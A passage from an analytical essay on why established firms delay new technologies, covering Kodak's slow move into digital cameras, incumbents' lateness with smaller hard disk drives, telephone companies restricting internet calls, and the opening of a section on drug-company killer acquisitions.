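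Canon had started selling its RC701 a year earlier, in July 1986, for $2,595. A newspaper that also bought Canon's viewer, color printer and telephone transmitter paid about $32,000 for the set. Canon is a weaker comparison than Sony because it sold film cameras, which electronic cameras could replace, but it did not depend on film sales.

| Camera | On sale | Price | Main intended buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
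| Canon RC701 | July 1986 | $2,595 | Newspapers |
| Kodak Megaplus | Late 1986 (first orders) | $11,500–$18,000 | Laboratories and factories |
| Sony Mavica | 1987 (United States) | $4,000 | Newspapers |
| Kodak DCS | May 1991 | $20,000–$25,000 | Professional photographers |
| Apple QuickTake 100, made by Kodak | 1994 | $749 | Consumers |

Digital cameras first outsold film cameras 27 years after Sasson's prototype. For the first 11 of those years, neither Sony nor Canon had an electronic still camera on the market, so Kodak's film profits cannot explain that part of the delay. Kodak began selling a portable electronic still camera about five years after Canon did, although Kodak's model, the DCS, had more than three times as many pixels. Kodak was also among the first companies to sell digital cameras to consumers.

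Every manufacturer was held back because consumers were waiting mainly for better and cheaper equipment. In the mid-1990s, a digital camera that could match film cost thousands of dollars. Some models needed ten AA batteries to take 70 pictures. Large image files strained home computers, and in 1996 a Canon inkjet printer could take ten minutes to print one color photograph.

Kodak did not keep rivals out of the digital camera market. If it had, the comparison would be misleading. It required other manufacturers to license its fundamental patents on digital cameras, which presumably added to their costs, but the licenses allowed them to compete. By 1999 numerous competitors had entered and were driving prices down.

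Kodak's film profits therefore caused only a short delay. Professional photographers may have waited two extra years, from the 1989 camera to the 1991 DCS, and few could have afforded the 1989 camera if it had cost as much as the DCS. For ordinary buyers the delay was probably close to zero. An earlier professional camera might have brought prices down slightly sooner, but a product that sold fewer than 1,000 units in four years would not have made sensors much cheaper.

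Film profits may even have helped, because they paid for the research. Few companies could have lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year on electronic photography without another business to cover the losses.

### How film shaped Kodak's strategy

The film business more clearly affected which digital products Kodak chose to make. Several were hybrids of digital technology and film. The best known was the Photo CD, which Kodak announced in 1990 and introduced in 1992. Customers took photographs on film, and the shop that developed them also put them on a compact disc, which held about 100 images and cost $20. A player costing $350 to $500 displayed the images on a television.

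The Photo CD adapted digital photography to protect film sales, since each disc required a film purchase. Vinokurova and Kapoor write that Kodak also wanted buyers to find the lower resolution of competing digital cameras unacceptable. Fujifilm, another film manufacturer, had demonstrated a similar system in 1984, which supports the idea that companies developed hybrids of film and digital because they had film to sell.

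Images on Kodak's Photo CD had about 18 million pixels each, while a $900 electronic camera of the time captured about 300,000. The Photo CD still failed, partly because Kodak marketed it to consumers when it was better suited to businesses that used many pictures, such as real estate firms.

Kodak tried again in 1996 with the Advanced Photo System, a new film format developed with Fuji, Minolta, Canon and Nikon to stimulate demand for film before digital cameras became competitive. The system's more expensive cameras had some digital features, such as a preview screen. The companies expected to sell 8 million cameras in 1997 but sold fewer than half that many. Canon and Nikon had no film business on Kodak's scale, so their participation suggests that film also looked like a reasonable bet to companies with less to protect.

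Kodak's film-digital hybrids used money and engineers that it could have put into digital cameras. Kodak bore most of that cost itself. It and its rivals were also selling digital cameras in those years, so buyers who wanted a camera without film could get one.

Managers also judged new businesses against film. They thought digital photography might, at worst, earn the thin margins of consumer electronics, and they looked for something more profitable. In 1988 Kodak bought Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion, taking on debt that later made it harder to keep investing. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, recalled that film was the only business generating significant cash. He sold the drug business to concentrate on photography, but digital projects still lost $440 million in 1997, the year he had expected them to break even.

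The money Kodak spent on Sterling alone would have covered that loss more than eleven times. Even so, spending that money on digital cameras probably wouldn't have created a mass market much sooner. As Shih explains, digital imaging depended on general-purpose semiconductor technology, which was improving at its own pace and was well outside Kodak's expertise.

Kodak's last major attempt at a new consumer business was inkjet printing, which it entered in 2007. Printer ink was one of the few products with margins close to film's. But smartphones soon let people take and share pictures without printing them, and they also replaced most of the digital cameras that Kodak had by then learned to sell.

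### Pressure from investors

Managers who wanted to move faster also had to persuade shareholders. In *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010), Benner studied how the analysts who advise investors reacted when established companies, including Kodak and the instant-film maker Polaroid, responded to digital photography or internet telephone calls. According to the Star Tribune's summary of her research, the analysts preferred incremental change to breakthroughs. INFORMS, which published the study, warned in *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010) that analysts' reluctance to recommend such companies might be harming them as they tried to adapt. Benner's earlier study of the same industries, *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities*, found that analysts' reports mostly did not mention the new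 technologies.

In the waiting model, this pressure works like a higher discount rate, r, which favors another year of film income over an early start in digital cameras. It could also encourage hybrids, which might bring some growth without obviously threatening current earnings.

Benner's evidence concerns the analysts' reactions, so it cannot show how long their pressure delayed deployment. The effect on Kodak's spending seems to have been modest, since the company kept funding digital photography through years of complaints. The analysts also had a reasonable case. One described Kodak's work on electronic photography as a ten-year "panic," and the business took another decade to break even. Their skepticism was about profits, and an analyst could expect digital cameras to succeed while correctly predicting poor profits for Kodak.

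### The case for inertia

Some researchers put less weight on incentives and more on habit. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti studied Polaroid in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000). As Vinokurova and Kapoor summarize the paper, it argues that managers' beliefs about how their company makes money can stop a new product even after engineers have developed it. If managers believe that profit comes from film, a camera that uses none may look like a bad business regardless of its sales forecasts. This explanation fits the two cameras that Kodak developed in the late 1980s and did not sell. It fits less well with the Megaplus, the DCS and the QuickTake, because any profit from them came from the hardware.

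Lucas and Goh (2009), in *Disruptive technology*, blame Kodak's middle managers, culture and rigid bureaucracy. In their account, successive chief executives tried to change the company, but middle managers could not learn to "think digitally." The five-year gap between Canon's camera and the DCS could therefore be due to a slow organization as easily as to a desire to protect film sales. It could also be due to the extra work of building a camera with a much better sensor.

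Vinokurova and Kapoor found limited evidence of inertia. For their draft, they interviewed 27 former Kodak decision-makers. The interviewees had some reason to defend the company's record, but Vinokurova and Kapoor checked the interviews against annual reports, internal documents and press coverage from the time. Shih, one of the 27, calls the charge that Kodak compromised its digital work to protect film "overblown." He points out that his division was separate from the film business and built a leading position in digital cameras.

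He also describes behavior consistent with Lucas and Goh's account. Some managers from the film business felt entitled to jobs in the new divisions or wanted control over the sales channels for digital products, which led to internal fights. In 2003, when digital cameras were already outselling film cameras worldwide, Kodak merged the consumer digital division with the professional and film divisions.

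## Hard disk drive makers, 1981 to 1998: how much delay came from protecting old products

Kodak may have been slow out of habit or because it wanted to protect film, and it is hard to tell which from one company's history. Hard disk drives provide better evidence because dozens of manufacturers faced the same decision, and a trade publication recorded what each did every year.

A hard disk drive stores a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks. Manufacturers grouped drives by disk diameter, which shrank in steps from 14 inches to 2.5. Desktop computers mostly used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. In 1983 Rodime, a Scottish start-up, became the first firm to make 3.5-inch drives in volume. Buyers came to prefer them around 1992, and by 1998 the larger drives had almost disappeared.

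Established manufacturers tended to be late to each new drive size. In the 2013 working paper version of his study, the economist Mitsuru Igami found that only about half of them ever adopted the next size, and those did so about two years later than new firms. Even after he accounted for differences in region, type of company and number of competitors, an established manufacturer was about half as likely as a new firm to adopt in any given year.

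### Christensen's explanation

Clayton Christensen developed his theory of disruption by studying this industry. In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), he argued that the leading manufacturers got into trouble by serving their best customers well. Those customers wanted more storage, so the manufacturers worked hard on the components that would provide it. Smaller drives held less, so the leaders ignored the new markets where people valued a light, compact drive. New firms sold to those markets, and their drives improved quickly until they were good enough for the leaders' own customers.

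*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) explains how Christensen turned this history into a general theory. Technology often improves faster than customers' needs grow, so incumbents sell more performance than many buyers can use, which leaves room for a simpler or cheaper product. Most innovations are "sustaining," meaning they improve a product in ways its main customers already value. A disruptive innovation is worse by those standards, but it has other qualities that attract buyers at the edge of the market. Incumbents see little reason to invest in it because it promises lower margins and smaller sales, and their existing customers cannot use it.

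The delay does not seem to have come from a lack of engineering skill. Christensen compared how much performance engineers at established and new firms got from the same components, and found no statistically significant difference. Yet by 1988 Seagate, a major maker of 5.25-inch drives, was losing desktop sales to 3.5-inch drives. In 1993 it was a weak third in drives for personal computers, behind Conner Peripherals and Quantum.

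In Christensen's account, managers reject small drives because they expect to sell few of them. Managers who fear cannibalization instead expect small drives to sell, but partly by taking sales from larger ones. The existing business causes the delay in both cases, but managers are protecting its profits only in the second.

### The choice each firm faced

Igami studied how much of the incumbents' lateness came from cannibalization. He built his data set by hand from the *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual industry publication that covered 178 firms over 23 years. He focused on the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, which involved 11 incumbents and 14 potential entrants. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed directly.

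He first used prices and shipments to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes. He then worked out what the drives cost to make and how much profit each firm would earn with any given number of competitors.

The last step concerned the firms' decisions. Each year in the model, an incumbent that sells only the old drive compares three options:

- Exit: the price it can get for the business
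- Stay: β × V(old)
- Adopt: β × V(both) − the cost of adopting

V(old) is the value, from next year on, of a firm that sells only the old drive, and V(both) is the value of one that sells both. β converts next year's money into today's. Each option also includes a random amount that only the firm knows, which is why similar firms can choose differently. A potential entrant can either pay to enter, which gives it β × V(new), or give up for good.

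These options include the replacement effect. Suppose that, after discounting, a firm selling only old drives is worth 5 and a firm selling only new ones is worth 6. A firm selling both is worth 8 instead of 11, because its two products take sales from each other. A newcomer therefore gains 6 by launching the new drive, while the incumbent gains 3. If launching costs the newcomer 4.6 and the incumbent 2, the newcomer still has the larger net gain, 1.4 against 1.

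Igami solved the model backward from 1998, with each firm anticipating how its rivals would act. He then estimated the adoption costs by finding the values that made the firms' actual decisions most likely, which were $1.99 billion for an incumbent and $4.60 billion for a new firm. By these estimates, incumbents adopted late even though adopting cost them less.

The model also includes preemption, the incentive to adopt before rivals do. Its effect shows in the estimated chance that an incumbent would adopt in a given year, which rose to 37 percent in 1988, just before demand took off, and then dropped to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were selling the small drives, so it was no longer profitable for another firm to join them.

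### Removing one force at a time

Igami measured the gap in each year by comparing the share of incumbents that had adopted by then with the share of new firms that had. In the estimated model, incumbents trailed by an average of 10.32 percentage points over the first half of the period. He then reran the model three times, changing one force each time.

| Simulation | What Igami changed | Average gap (percentage points) |
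|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | Nothing | 10.32 |
| No cannibalization | Split each incumbent into separate old-drive and new-drive firms | 5.27 |
| No preemption | Firms ignore their own effect on rivals' decisions | 16.45 |
| Equal costs | Adopting costs $3.30 billion for everyone | 51.73 |

To remove cannibalization, he gave each incumbent's new-drive business its own management, which could launch without worrying about the old drives. Christensen came to favor a similar remedy, in which an incumbent sets up an independent unit to pursue the disruptive product. Quantum, a successful maker of 8-inch drives, did something similar after almost completely missing the 5.25-inch generation. As its revenue collapsed in 1986 and 1987, it absorbed a partly owned subsidiary that made a 3.5-inch product and built a new business around it.

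Splitting the incumbents cut the gap from 10.32 to 5.27, a fall of 49 percent, but the working paper and Igami's 2011 draft both put cannibalization's share at 51 percent or more. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017, Igami raised the figure to at least 57 percent.

The remaining 43 percent of the gap is not a measure of inertia, because the other two forces, preemption and cost differences, worked in the incumbents' favor. Removing either one widened the gap. Without preemption, it grew by 59 percent. With equal costs, it grew fivefold, and no more than two incumbents were selling the new drives at any time. The forces also interact, so their separate effects need not add up to the whole gap.

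Fifty-seven percent of a two-year lag is a little over one year. This conversion is rough because Igami did not measure the gap in years, and the two-year lag covers every change in disk size and excludes incumbents that never adopted.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

Igami assumed that every firm knew in advance how demand and production costs would develop. This rules out the mistake Christensen describes, in which managers underestimate the market for a small drive. If such mistakes held incumbents back, the estimated cost of adopting would include their effect, because Igami inferred that cost from what firms did. The dollar amounts are also hard to take literally. Rodime was successful for a time with revenue of over $100 million, a small fraction of the $4.60 billion that entry supposedly cost.

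Igami interprets the incumbents' lower cost of innovation, $1.99 billion against $4.60 billion for a new firm, as evidence that inertia did not make them late. But the new firm's cost also covered entry into the industry, and the firm could recover $4.00 billion by selling the business. Igami is inclined to count only the remaining $0.60 billion as the cost of innovation, which is less than a third of the incumbents' cost. The incumbents may therefore have found innovation harder than new firms did.

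The cost advantage also depends on how much firms cared about future profits. Igami's main estimates value a dollar next year at 88 cents today. At 82 cents, the estimated cost of adopting is higher for incumbents ($1.72 billion) than for new firms ($1.42 billion), and the model fits individual firms' decisions somewhat better. He preferred 88 cents partly because lower values produced too many exits and too few adoptions. His sensitivity tests show how the discount rate changes the estimated costs, but not how it changes cannibalization's share of the gap.

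His definition of potential entrants probably makes incumbents look slower than they were, because he counted a new firm only once it had announced a product's specifications, and by then most were close to entering. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, since he found incumbents half as likely to adopt in a given year using a broader definition that should favor them.

One weakness of the simulation without cannibalization is that splitting every incumbent in two adds independent sellers to the market, which changes the profits that all firms can expect. Igami considered making the two drives stop competing for buyers instead, but the results depended heavily on how he divided the market between them. His demand model also assumes that when the small drive improves, it takes buyers from the large drive and from other storage devices in proportion to their market shares, so part of the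 cannibalization comes from that assumption.

"Roughly half" is a safer summary than 57 percent, and it applies only to this change in disk size. The 2.5-inch drives used in notebook computers, for example, would have taken fewer sales from desktop drives, so cannibalization would explain less of the delay and Christensen's explanation might account for more.

### How long buyers waited

Igami's percentage is a share of the gap between incumbents and new firms. It does not measure how long the public waited for 3.5-inch drives, because new firms were selling them while the incumbents held back. At the peak, ten new firms and seven incumbents were selling them.

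Some of his other simulations suggest that buyers lost little from the delay. In one, the government paid the incumbents' entire cost of adopting the small drives, and the number of incumbents selling them peaked at eight in 1987 instead of five in 1989. But buyers' total benefit through 1998, net of what they paid for the drives, was slightly lower with the subsidy ($127.2 billion) than without it ($127.7 billion). The market was still small in the late 1980s, and the subsidized incumbents discouraged new firms from entering. In another simulation, five of the new firms appeared two years earlier, and buyers' benefit rose by only 1.5 percent.

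In this model, even a monopolist would have adopted the small drive in 1986, the same year as a planner who counted buyers' benefits as well as profits. Both would have waited for demand to grow. But the monopolist would have charged much more, leaving buyers with less than half the benefit they received under competition.

Buyers had more to lose from a firm that could keep competitors out. In 1986 Rodime obtained a patent on the idea of a 3.5-inch drive and began suing competitors. Several paid for licenses before appeals court rulings in 1995 and 1996 weakened its claims. In Igami's simulation of a surprise 1988 ruling that gave Rodime a monopoly, buyers' benefit fell by 47 percent. Rodime was a newcomer with no older drives to protect, but such a ruling would have given it the kind of control over competitors that AT&T had through its ban on outside equipment.

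### A review of 77 cases

Christensen and his coauthor Michael Raynor applied the theory of disruption far beyond disk drives. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined all 77 examples from two of Christensen's books. They asked experts on each case whether it fit four elements of the theory, and revealed which theory they were testing only at the end of each interview. In *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017), King notes that this sample should have favored Christensen, because the examples were his own.

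The experts found all four elements in only seven of the 77 cases, or 9 percent. According to Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), incumbents were steadily improving their products in 53 cases but had overshot their customers' needs in only 17. A medical expert asked about surgery wondered what overshoot would mean there, since patients would hardly object to a lower risk of death. Incumbents could respond to the new product in 47 cases, and they lost substantial market share in 48.

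The 9 percent figure comes from a strict test, because a case had to show all four elements and overshoot alone ruled out 60 cases. But if the elements were unrelated, four or five cases would be expected to show all of them by chance. The actual number was seven, which is not much higher, and that is a problem for a theory that treats the elements as parts of one process.

The incumbent's ability to respond is the most important element for claims about delay. In the 30 cases where experts doubted that ability, the wish to protect an old product cannot explain much, because the firm had nothing ready to withhold. National postal services, for example, had neither the skills nor the control over prices and labor to build an email business that could beat AOL. King and Baatartogtokh also found that newcomers outnumbered incumbents in at least 30 percent of the cases. With so many firms trying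 different ideas, one of the newcomers was likely to find the best one first.

An incumbent can also be right to ignore a new product. Christensen and his colleague Joseph Bower once warned that disk drive makers' neglect of 1.8-inch drives looked "eerily familiar." Gary Marks, a vice president at Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, and he turned out to be right. By 2015 manufacturers had stopped making 1.8-inch drives, and the larger sizes dominated the industry.

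Defenders of the theory replied in the same magazine with *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere objected that the review relied on only 79 experts for 77 industries and that the theory has more than four elements, and he counted more than 40 articles that had already tested it. The small number of experts is a reasonable concern, because one person's judgment could decide a case. But a few mistakes would not turn seven matches into a majority, and requiring more elements could only reduce the number of matches.

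Christensen defended the theory by saying that people had misunderstood it and overlooked later improvements. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, by Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, makes this argument and describes some of the changes. One change extended the theory to products that first sell to people who had not been buying anything similar. Such a product may not need customers whom incumbents have overserved, so this change could make the theory fit some of the 60 cases without overshoot. King is skeptical of explanations that arrive after a prediction has failed. He points out that Christensen used the theory to dismiss the iPhone, then later called it disruptive after all, but to personal computers rather than other phones.

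## Telephone companies and internet calls, 1995 to 2015

Telephone companies, unlike disk drive makers, could sometimes stop a newcomer from selling to their customers. From 1995 onward, software let people talk over the internet for a fraction of the price of a long-distance call. Many callers got their internet access from a company that also sold them telephone service, and some of these companies blocked internet calls or prohibited them in their contracts. In the United States, these restrictions probably delayed internet calling by a few months at home and by little more than a year on mobile networks. Some European mobile customers waited longer.

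### How internet calls avoid per-minute charges

A traditional telephone call keeps a circuit open between two callers, and telephone companies usually charged for long-distance calls by the minute. Voice over internet protocol (VoIP) turns speech into digital data, compresses it, and sends it over the internet in small packets, alongside email and web pages. Software at the other end puts the packets back in order, covers the gaps left by late or missing ones, and plays the sound.

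IEEE Spectrum's *Voice Over IP* reports that in the early 1990s the Israeli company VocalTec found a way to compress speech to 10 kilobits per second, which the slow modems of the time could carry. At that rate, an hour of speech uses about 4.5 megabytes. An internet provider that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from that hour, even if the callers are on different continents.

VocalTec launched the first commercial VoIP software in 1995. At first, callers had to take turns talking, as on a citizens band radio. That June, a new version let both callers talk at once. JTA's *Internet Users to Communicate Better* (1995) valued the new version at $69 and reported that the internet provider NETCOM would give it to its 110,000 subscribers for free.

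VoIP was technically ready in 1995 for a few enthusiasts, but it could not replace a telephone because both callers needed computers running the same software. In 1997, an exchange called ITXC first made it fairly easy to call ordinary telephones. Vonage, which sold VoIP as a home telephone service, signed up its first residential subscriber in March 2002, and Skype followed in 2003. For households that wanted to replace their telephone line, 2002 is the better date for technical readiness.

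### The 1996 petition

Long-distance companies objected to internet calling while it was still crude. In March 1996, America's Carriers Telecommunication Association (ACTA), a trade group of mainly small and medium-sized carriers (Freiden, *Dialing for dollars*), asked the FCC to stop companies from selling VoIP software. In its press release, *FCC Petitioned to Stop Misuse of the Internet!* (1996), ACTA calculated that internet access cost 3.3 cents a minute, compared with 22 cents for the average residential long-distance call. Both callers had to be online, so a fairer figure would have been 6.7 cents, still less than a third of the long-distance price.

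ACTA argued that voice calls would slow the internet for everyone else. It also complained that its members had to get the FCC's approval and file tariffs, while software companies did not. The second complaint had some merit, but ACTA also warned in its petition of "serious economic hardship" for long-distance companies.

The Clinton administration opposed the petition. In a letter to the FCC, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (1996) argued that VoIP companies sold goods, much as handset makers did, and did not carry calls. It also described internet calling as "limited and cumbersome," with no assurance that a call would go through. The FCC never granted the petition. Florida's regulators rejected a similar petition that December in their *Order Denying Petition for Declaratory Ruling, Institution of Rulemaking and Injunctive Relief* (1996).

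ACTA needed a regulator's help because its members generally did not control their customers' internet connections. In 1996 most internet users dialed their provider over a local telephone line. As broadband replaced dial-up, local telephone and cable companies became the internet providers for many homes, and mobile carriers began selling internet access alongside their voice plans. These companies could block VoIP themselves, as Amazon later could block AI shopping agents.

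### Madison River and Vonage

Vonage and its competitors offered unlimited internet calling for as little as $20 a month. In early 2005, Vonage complained to the FCC that a subsidiary of Madison River Communications, which owned several rural telephone companies in the American Southeast and Midwest, had blocked Vonage's service for as many as 200 customers. *Phone Company Settles in Blocking of Internet Calls* (Krim, 2005) reported that customers who had given up their ordinary phone lines could not call 911.

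The subsidiary had blocked certain ports, the numbers that computers use to direct internet traffic to the right application. Blocking the ports VoIP uses can stop internet calls without affecting email or the web.

The FCC opened its inquiry into Madison River on February 11, 2005, and announced a settlement 20 days later. Under the *Consent Decree* (2005), the company paid $15,000 and agreed not to block VoIP ports or otherwise prevent customers from using VoIP. The settlement included no finding that Madison River had broken the law, and the agreement lasted 30 months at most.

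The payment came to $75 for each customer in Vonage's complaint, less than the price of four months of VoIP service. It was too small to deter a large company, so any deterrent effect came from the order to stop and the speed of the FCC's response. Madison River declined to comment, citing its plans to sell shares. It never confirmed that it blocked the calls to protect its telephone revenue, though that is the obvious explanation.

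Other companies may have interfered less openly. Nuvio, another VoIP company, said two cable companies appeared to be degrading its calls. When its customers complained, the cable companies told them the problems would disappear if they switched to the cable company's voice service. Nuvio had an interest in the matter and did not name the companies. But its chief executive was right that delays and occasional dropped calls are harder to prove than outright blocking, so the official record probably understates the interference.

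### The iPhone contract

The restriction on the iPhone came to light incidentally, during an FCC inquiry into Apple's treatment of Google Voice, an app that gave users one number for all their telephones. In July 2009 journalists reported that Apple had declined to approve the app. In a letter to Apple, *Google Voice and related iPhone applications* (2009), the FCC asked whether AT&T had been involved. AT&T, a successor to part of the Bell System, was the iPhone's only American carrier.

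Apple took responsibility for the decision on Google Voice. Fortune's *AT&T* (2009) notes that Google Voice did not use VoIP over AT&T's network. But Apple's and AT&T's replies on August 21 revealed that Apple had agreed not to enable VoIP calls over AT&T's service without AT&T's consent. Free Press' *AT&T-Apple Deny And Confirm Blocking VoIP* (2009) quotes the clause from both letters. AT&T's version of the clause also covered Wi-Fi, but in practice VoIP apps worked over Wi-Fi and dropped the call when the user moved out of range, according to ABC News' *AT&T to take a "fresh look" at Internet calling for the iPhone* (2009).

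The old AT&T had published its ban on outside equipment in its tariffs, where competitors could read and challenge it. But the iPhone clause was in a private contract, and AT&T had said that it "does not manage or approve applications" for Apple's App Store.

AT&T explained its reasons unusually directly in its letter, which Fierce Network's *More questions than answers* quotes at length. AT&T and Apple had priced the iPhone assuming that its users would bring in a certain amount of revenue each month. Both wanted assurances that VoIP would not reduce revenue from voice plans. AT&T argued that the phone would probably have cost more without the agreement.

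AT&T's point about the price is plausible, because the company subsidized the phone and recovered the money through monthly bills. But it could have recovered the same money by charging more for data. Restricting VoIP put more of the cost on people who made many calls and would have saved money by using it.

AT&T also cited the risk of congestion on its network, but it dropped the restriction on October 6, 46 days after sending its letter, so congestion could hardly have been a serious obstacle. The App Store had opened in July 2008, so the clause kept other companies' VoIP apps off AT&T's cellular network for about 15 months.

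### The European survey

The best evidence on how common such restrictions were comes from Europe. *A view of traffic management and other practices resulting in restrictions* (2012), by the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), reports the results of a questionnaire that national regulators sent to their countries' main internet and mobile operators in December 2011. BEREC received answers from 414 operators through 32 national regulators. It left out 33 mobile companies that used other operators' networks, because many could not describe the restrictions precisely. The remaining 266 fixed and 115 mobile operators served about 140 million fixed and 200 million mobile internet subscribers.

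Of the 115 mobile operators, 28 restricted VoIP for at least some customers. BEREC estimated that this affected between 21 and 39 percent of mobile internet users, a range that reflects the 18 percent it could not classify. BEREC urged "extreme caution" with its subscriber figures because some operators had not supplied any.

These percentages overstate how many people could not make internet calls. In 44 percent of cases, the mobile operator prohibited VoIP in the contract but did not block it technically. Some operators restricted VoIP only on certain plans. Customers on those plans might have been able to pay more for one that allowed it, which would have offset some of the operator's lost voice revenue.

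### Congestion, security and contract terms

Congestion, one of several reasons operators gave for restricting traffic, was a real problem on mobile networks, but it is a weak explanation for singling out internet calls, which use little data. Some fixed operators gave these calls priority at busy times. Data caps were already in place at 83 percent of mobile operators, so a customer who used up an allowance on calls put no more data on the network than one who used it on video.

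The survey also found that 44 percent of mobile operators' restrictions on VoIP existed only in the contract, compared with 12 percent of their restrictions on peer-to-peer file sharing, which can fill a network with traffic. An operator worried about capacity would have good reason to enforce its restriction, while one worried about revenue might be satisfied if the contract discouraged enough customers. The difference therefore suggests that VoIP restrictions were meant to protect revenue, but does not prove it, because some operators may have found VoIP difficult to detect.

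Security had even less to do with internet calls. About a quarter of operators cited security or network integrity for some of their practices, but the most common security measure was blocking a port that spammers used to send email. BEREC (2012) noted in its preliminary findings that some of these measures were actually used to manage congestion.

The operators' best defense was that customers had agreed to the terms. European law required operators to disclose restrictions on internet calls, so a customer could in principle choose another plan or company. That defense held only where an unrestricted alternative existed and switching was easy, and BEREC found large differences between countries.

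Some operators also complained that internet companies used their networks without paying their fair share of the costs. BEREC (2012) found no evidence that these costs were going unpaid, since both users and internet companies already paid for their connections. It preferred that operators manage congestion without singling out particular applications.

### What ended the blocking

FCC inquiries ended both American restrictions. AT&T also faced possible new rules, because the FCC's chairman had recently called for mobile networks to follow net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Free Press' *FCC Actions Pushed AT&T to Stop VoIP Blocking* credits the agency with AT&T's reversal. Free Press had campaigned for net neutrality rules, but the timing supports its account.

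Competition may have contributed to AT&T's decision. On the day AT&T gave way, Verizon and Google announced that they would bring Android phones with Google Voice to Verizon's network (Elmer-DeWitt, *What AT&T's bombshell means for Apple*, 2009). But Google Voice still needed an ordinary cellular voice connection, so Verizon was not yet offering what AT&T had restricted.

The British mobile operator Three, which began selling a phone with free Skype calls in late 2007, is a clearer example of a rival network. It is a useful comparison because it was newer and had fewer voice customers to lose. However, the phone sent part of each call over the ordinary voice network, so the service does not show that Three's data network was ready for VoIP.

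European legislators eventually prohibited operators from blocking VoIP to protect their voice revenue. In 2011 KPN, the largest Dutch telephone company, announced plans to charge mobile customers extra for VoIP and messaging apps. The Dutch parliament responded with a net neutrality law, which took effect in 2013. The European Union adopted its own regulation in November 2015 and began applying it in April 2016. Both laws prohibit operators from blocking or slowing particular applications, with exceptions for congestion and security.

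American rules were less stable. In 2010 the FCC prohibited mobile carriers from blocking apps that competed with their own voice services. A court struck down that rule in 2014, and the FCC adopted broader ones in 2015. By then carriers had less reason to block internet calls, because in 2012 Verizon and AT&T had introduced plans with unlimited calling that charged according to data use. A customer on such a plan who switches to VoIP costs the carrier no domestic voice revenue and may use more of the data it sells.

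### Internet calls sold by telephone companies

The companies that owned the networks also sold VoIP, often in a form much like ordinary telephone service. The FCC first required all providers whose VoIP customers could both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them to report their subscribers at the end of 2008. The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2010) reports 21.3 million subscriptions. VoIP could have separated telephone service from the line into the house, but 81 percent of these subscriptions came in a package with broadband. Only 13 percent let customers use the service from any broadband connection, such as one in a hotel.

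Established local telephone companies sold only about 530,000 internet telephone (VoIP) subscriptions, while cable companies, Vonage and other competitors sold the rest. Among residential customers, VoIP made up 77 percent of the competitors' telephone connections but about 0.3 percent of the established companies' connections.

Cannibalization probably explains part of this difference, and the investor pressure that Benner found in her study of analysts may also explain part of it. But these companies already had working copper networks, and many customers gained little from replacing a working telephone line with VoIP, so even a company unconcerned about cannibalization might have waited to deploy it.

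The established companies remained slow to switch to VoIP. By June 2025, it accounted for 42 percent of their residential connections and 97 percent of their competitors', according to the FCC's *Voice Telephone Services* (2026). Mobile carriers had a stronger technical reason to change, because fourth-generation networks carry voice as internet data.

### How long callers waited

The FCC's counts of VoIP lines and conventional lines ("switched access lines" in FCC terms) can be used to estimate the delay for home and office telephones in the United States. The figures for December 2009 and June 2011 come from later reports in the same series.

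| Date | Conventional lines | VoIP subscriptions | VoIP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | 141 million | 21 million | 13% |
| December 2009 | 127 million | 26 million | 17% |
| June 2011 | 112 million | 34 million | 23% |
| June 2025 | 15 million | 63 million | 81% |

From the end of 2008 to June 2011, VoIP gained about 5 million subscriptions a year, while conventional lines fell by almost 12 million a year. If both trends had continued, VoIP would have overtaken conventional lines in early 2016. The deployment gap would then have been about 14 years, measured from Vonage's first residential subscriber in 2002.

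Blocking can explain very little of the delay in VoIP adoption. The Madison River complaint involved about 200 customers. Even if interference by internet providers had kept 10,000 times as many, or 2 million, from using VoIP by the end of 2008, adoption would have been only about five months behind, at 5 million new subscriptions a year. Telephone companies also could not block calls carried on cable companies' own wires, and cable companies sold much of the VoIP service.

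Most of the delay in adopting internet calling at home had causes other than the telephone companies' business models. VoIP needed a broadband connection, and early services had trouble getting calls through home routers and firewalls. Many people also already had a working telephone. Telephone companies may have contributed to the delay by introducing broadband slowly, but the subscriber counts don't show how much of that slowness was due to the ordinary cost of upgrading a network.

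The FCC's figures are less useful for mobile calling because they exclude Skype's services and do not show how often people make internet calls on their phones. AT&T's restriction lasted about 15 months for outside apps, so it could have delayed them by at most that long. The actual delay may have been shorter, because some apps were not ready when the App Store opened and people could still call over Wi-Fi.

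European restrictions could last longer. An operator that prohibited VoIP in 2009 could have kept the ban for seven years, until the EU regulation applied. But many restrictions were not enforced, the Dutch law came three years before the European one, and some customers could change plans or operators. The evidence is consistent with a delay of a few years for perhaps a fifth of Europe's mobile internet users and little or no delay for most of the others.

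## Drug companies that buy rival projects and end them

A drug company can buy a competing drug that is still in development and stop the work. Economists call this a killer acquisition. The best available estimate is that 5 to 7 percent of acquired drug projects end this way. Most drug projects fail anyway, so patients probably lose at most a few new drugs a year.

### Acthar and Synacthen

The usual example is Questcor, which sold Acthar, a hormone drug for infantile spasms, a rare seizure disorder. JD Supra reports that the rights to Acthar cost $100,000 in 2001. A vial sold for $40 that year and for more than $34,000 by January 2017, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency. Treating one infant could cost over $100,000.

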